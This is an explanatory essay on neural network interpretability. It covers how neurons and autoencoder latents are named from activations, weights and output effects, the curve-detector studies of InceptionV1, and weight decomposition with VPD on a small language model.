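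The examples matter as much as the vocabulary. Suppose a neuron detects blurred backgrounds, but the 20 photographs that activate it most all show dogs. A model given those photographs will probably propose "dog". An agent could then test this name on generated pictures of dogs and cats, but if the image generator blurs the background behind dogs more often, the test will confirm the wrong name. A picture of a dog in front of a sharp lawn would refute the name, as would a picture of a blurred street with no dog. The agent can generate both pictures in seconds, but it has no reason to do so until it considers blur as a possible explanation.

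## Using weights, gradients and outputs as well as activations

Testing more inputs, however well chosen, doesn't show what the rest of the network does with a unit's activation.

Suppose a network needs to compute how far an object is from the centre of a picture, but not which side it is on. Let x be the object's position, with positive values to the right of the centre. One neuron computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds the two.

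| Position x | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum (the next layer uses this) | Difference (nothing uses this) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

The first neuron is active only for objects on the right, so the name "object on the right" would pass any test on new pictures. A probe trained to tell right from left would also be perfectly accurate, because the difference between the two activations is x itself. But the network never distinguishes right from left. Even an intervention could mislead a researcher, because raising the first neuron's activation by 1 raises the sum by 1, which might look like evidence that the network uses the neuron to detect objects on the right.

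The next layer's weights are 1 and 1, which shows that it uses only the sum of the two activations. The gradient of that sum with respect to the activations shows the same thing, because it is (1, 1) for every picture. In a deep network, the gradient changes from input to input, which makes it harder to interpret.

### Structure that the network may not use

Critics of purely activation-based interpretability argue that this problem is general. Activations are transformations of the inputs, so they carry over relationships in the data whether or not the network uses them. Photographs contain far more relationships than any network could learn to use. An analysis of activations may therefore find patterns that are real but play no part in the network's computation.

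A related argument is about how to divide up what the network does use. Suppose a layer has one neuron that is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and another that is 1 for squares and 0 for circles. Two networks share this layer but differ in the next one.

| Picture | Activations (colour, shape) | First network computes colour and shape separately | Second network computes ReLU(colour + shape − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
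| Red square | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The first network uses "red" and "square" separately, and the second uses the combination "red square". No method that relies only on the shared layer can distinguish the two networks, because that layer's activations are identical in both.

A sparse autoencoder has a further difficulty, because its training favours having few latents active at once. Each picture needs two active latents if red, blue, square and circle have separate latents, but only one if each of the four combinations has its own. The autoencoder will therefore tend to learn latents for combinations such as "red square", even for the first network.

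One objection is that researchers can measure a direction's effect on the output, which addresses much of the first problem. If removing a direction doesn't change the output, the network probably doesn't use it. The critics accept this as evidence but consider it too weak, because a direction that is only close to the one the network uses will also have an effect, as the first neuron in the table of positions does.

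Others reply that the exact division matters less than the critics suggest. Researchers learn a great deal about what a network represents by finding "red square" and "red circle", and can add up their effects to get the effect of "red". The critics answer that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which also contain everything the network represents, but in an inconvenient combination. They argue that the task is to find the right combination, and that if this takes information about later layers, activations alone aren't enough. They concede that their argument isn't decisive and that studying activations could still be a useful first step.

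The reply seems strongest for monitoring, where a direction only has to track the right inputs. The division matters more for editing, because deleting "red square" from the first network would mean changing two variables that it also uses for red circles and blue squares.

### Reading a unit's effect on the next word

Language models are convenient for studying what a unit does because their output consists of words. An active unit adds a fixed list of numbers, its direction, to the running total that the model passes from layer to layer. In the last step, the model multiplies this total by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next.

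Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, used this in two ways. The first, VocabProj, skips the later layers and applies the last step directly to the unit's direction v:

token scores = W × LayerNorm(v),

where W is the final matrix and LayerNorm is a standard rescaling. If we ignore the rescaling, a unit with the direction (2, −1) gives a score of 2 to "battle" if that word's row in W is (1, 0), and a score of −3 to "truce" if its row is (−1, 1). The unit promotes "battle" and suppresses "truce".

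The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short random texts, fixes the unit's activation at a high value, and records how much each token's score changes on average. It is slower, but it includes the effects of the later layers. With both methods, a language model then writes a description based on the tokens at the top and bottom of the list.

One unit activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes words related to war. A name based on either fact alone would be misleading. Together they suggest that the unit helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

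Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones based on top-activating inputs, using thousands of sparse autoencoder latents and neurons from four language models. They used two tests:

- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation.
- For the output test, they amplified the unit while the model wrote short texts, then did the same with two other units chosen at random. A judge, also a language model, had to pick the set of texts that matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

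Input-based descriptions usually did better on the input test and output-based ones on the output test, often by a wide margin. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6 percent of the input-based descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71.2 percent for VocabProj and 74 percent for TokenChange. Combining all three sources generally gave the best results. For latents from Gemma-2-2B, the combination improved on the best single source by 6 to 10 percent on both tests.

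Even the combined descriptions often failed the output test. They passed about 66 percent of the time for latents trained on the running total between layers, but only 45 to 50 percent for units in the layers' MLP blocks, which add smaller changes to that total. The input test is lenient. A perfect pet detector would pass it with the description "dog", "pet" or "animal", as long as the five contrasting sentences contained no pets.

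Output evidence can also reveal the limits of a probing dataset. Researchers call a latent "dead" if it never activates on any text in the dataset. In some of the autoencoders for Gemma-2, up to 29 percent of latents are dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from the tokens that such latents promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62 percent of the dead latents from the running total and 9.1 percent of those from MLP blocks, so some latents had only seemed dead because the dataset lacked inputs that activate them. But in 73 percent of the successes, the prompt was just the marker that opens a text followed by a single token. Ordinary text contains few such inputs, so these latents may matter little in practice.

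VocabProj works poorly in early layers, probably because so much computation happens between them and the output. Both methods can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express, so they would work poorly for a unit that tracks a word's position in the text.

Somebody also has to interpret the list of tokens. The researchers compared input-based and VocabProj descriptions for 100 latents where both descriptions had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41 percent of the latents and had no clear relation for 13 percent. For 23 percent, the output-based description was a broader version of the input-based one, and for another 23 percent the two described different aspects of the latent. One latent in this last group activates on references to political events and promotes words such as "week" and "month". It might help the model to date political events, but neither list of examples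 tests this new hypothesis.

### Curve detectors, from drawings to weights

The most thorough attempt to establish what a few neurons detect is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which studies ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1. Each seems to respond to curves at its own orientation. The paper separates several claims this could involve. *Causality* means the neurons respond to curves rather than to something that accompanies them. *Generality* means they respond to many kinds of curve, whatever the colour or texture. *Purity* means they have no other meaningful function.

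Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of these neurons, 3b:379, show clocks, so its strongest activations don't establish what causes it to fire. Across the rest of the dataset, its activations also match curves less closely than its name suggests. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves in the opposing orientation and images with no curve. Nearly all the images with the strongest activations were curves, but strong activations are so rare that most of the curves in the dataset probably produce a weak response or none.

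When the researchers weighted images by how strongly they activated the neuron, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the total. They put much of the rest down to labelling errors, because attribution revealed faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had marked as having none. They may be right, but this uses the neuron's response to correct the labels meant to test it, so this part of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

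Drawings avoid the problem because whoever makes them knows what they contain. The researchers drew curves of many radii and orientations and measured the neuron's response to each. Simple arcs produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The arcs had no clock hands or numerals, so the neuron can respond strongly without a clock. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

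They then drew angles to test whether the neuron responded to any shape with the right orientation. Angles activated it less than curves did, and the response grew as the researchers gradually rounded the corner. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

A *tuning curve* plots a neuron's response as one property of the input varies. The researchers made tuning curves by rotating photographs that activated a curve neuron. The neuron's response fell as the photographs were rotated away from its preferred angle in either direction, while the response of the neuron for the next orientation rose. We would not expect this pattern from clock detectors, because a rotated clock is still a clock.

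All of this evidence comes from activations, although it covers the alternatives far better than a two-set comparison does. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) adds evidence from the weights. The curve neurons get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early detector to a later one, one for each relative position in the picture.

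The weights from an early detector to a later neuron with the same orientation are positive along an arc and slightly negative or zero around it. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so they suppress the later neuron.

Suppose that five positions along the arc have a weight of 1 and the other 20 have a weight of −0.2. If the early detector has an activation of 1 at the five positions on the arc and 0 elsewhere, it contributes 5. If it is active at five positions off the arc instead, it contributes −1, so the same small pieces of curve excite the neuron only when they line up along the arc.

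Unlike a probing dataset, weights apply to every possible input. A dataset without wolves can't reveal that a dog neuron responds to wolves, but a large positive weight from a wolf detector could. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of activation in the curve neurons' weights, though they didn't understand the many smaller weights. They also found that the units in the next layer that use the curve neurons include detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, which is also evidence that the network uses these neurons as curve detectors.

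Researchers tested their reading of InceptionV1's weights by building artificial neurons to replace the natural ones. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in curve detectors, without any training. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues report in *Curve Circuits* (2021) that the artificial neurons respond much like the natural ones to drawn curves of many radii and orientations. The method read from the weights is therefore enough to detect curves roughly as InceptionV1 does. But a close match on drawings doesn't rule out other triggers in photographs, and Olah and colleagues accept that some rare ones may exist.

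### What it takes to read a weight

Olah states that understanding the weights requires understanding the neurons. For example, a weight of 0.8 from one neuron to another can't be interpreted without knowing what the first neuron detects. Curve detectors are only a few layers above the input, so the researchers could start with the first layer's weights, which multiply pixels whose meaning is known, and work upwards. In a later layer, misidentifying what one neuron detects could lead to misinterpreting every neuron that depends on it.

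Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. In InceptionV1, they found a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top of its view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this information over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Someone who assumed these neurons detect only dogs would think a positive weight from the car detector to one of them was an error.

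Interpreting a neuron takes some judgement even when its circuit is well understood. In the layer after 3b, neuron 4a:406 looks like an upward-curve detector that also responds at two other angles. Photographs suggest that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and cite it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

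The work is also slow. The researchers expected to spend a week on the ten curve neurons but spent months. According to Olah, by 2020 the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, though not in this much detail.

### Splitting the weights into parts

If neurons are the wrong units to analyze, perhaps the weights can be divided in a better way. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed splitting all of a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be necessary for any one input.

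A small matrix shows how the second condition works:

W = [1 1; 1 −1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. We can split it by columns into [1 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 −1], or by rows into [1 1; 0 0] + [0 0; 1 −1]. Both splits are exact.

| Input | Parts needed if split by columns | Parts needed if split by rows |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |

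A network should be split by columns if it only receives inputs like the first two, and by rows if it only receives inputs like the last two. The correct split therefore depends on the data, even though the method divides up weights. A dataset that leaves out some kinds of input could lead to the wrong split, much as it can lead to the wrong name for a neuron.

Researchers first tried these methods on toy models with known mechanisms, and then on a single layer of GPT-2 small. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, roughly 40 times smaller than Gemma-2-2B. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 *subcomponents*, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input and adds to one direction in its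 output. Only about 10,000 of them did anything, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token.

Their method, VPD, trains a second network to estimate how important each subcomponent is for each token, from 0 to 1. Removing any combination of subcomponents with an importance of 0, wholly or partly, should not change the output. If one subcomponent raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, both count as important, because removing only one changes the score even though removing both does not.

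VPD can't test every combination, so it tests random ones and searches for those that do the most damage. Without this requirement, a method could create a separate component for every input and memorise the right outputs, which would reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works.

With all its subcomponents, the decomposed model nearly matched the original, with a loss of 2.72 compared with 2.71. Using only the important ones raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold the researchers set. The original model had reached that level after about 8 to 12 percent of its training. The search for damaging combinations also still finds them if it runs for long enough. The output's difference from the original, measured by KL divergence, was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. So some of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents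 matter in certain combinations.

The main alternatives to VPD are *transcoders*, which approximate a layer's computation using many latents, only a few of which are active at once. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD reproduced the model better for the same number of active parts. VPD no longer had a clear lead when the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same objectives, though the transcoders were more prone to overfit their own objective.

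VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents even as the researchers increased the number available eightfold, whereas transcoders kept using the extra capacity for narrower latents. This is some evidence that VPD's subcomponents reflect the network's structure rather than the size the researchers chose.

### Six parts or 150

One case in the study shows that a short explanation can mislead. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents responsible and found six that were enough to raise this probability to 0.895. These six form two paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the position of the next word, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns.

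But these six don't explain the prediction. When Bushnaq and colleagues restored the most damaging combination of the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, because the six promote "her" but don't suppress the paths that would lead to other words. An explanation that withstood most of this interference needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability dropped to 0.443. The researchers think many published circuits probably have the same flaw, because people seldom test them against damaging combinations.

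Another test is to edit the model. The researchers found a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly at all on colons elsewhere. By changing its output direction, they made the model complete emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face. But they had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with less damage to other text. In a smaller experiment, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* reports that performance improved when training changed only the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German.

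When the researchers announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. The largest language model they have fully decomposed so far has 67 million parameters, and they traced only a few of its behaviours by hand.

The subcomponents also need labels, which a language model writes from example texts, and some of the labels are wrong or incomplete. Two subcomponents in the second layer of the model being studied tend to be active just after the first token of a text, whatever the words are, but their labels don't mention this. Another, on the path from "princess" to "her", responds to female names and passages about women, but also to scientific writing. Bushnaq and colleagues consider it polysemantic, though the two kinds of text might share something nobody has noticed.

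Better decomposition can't remove the need to look at inputs. Someone who knew every weight in a classifier that separates A from B would still have to look at inputs to find out what A and B are, because the same weights could separate dogs from cars in one dataset and lawns from garages in another.
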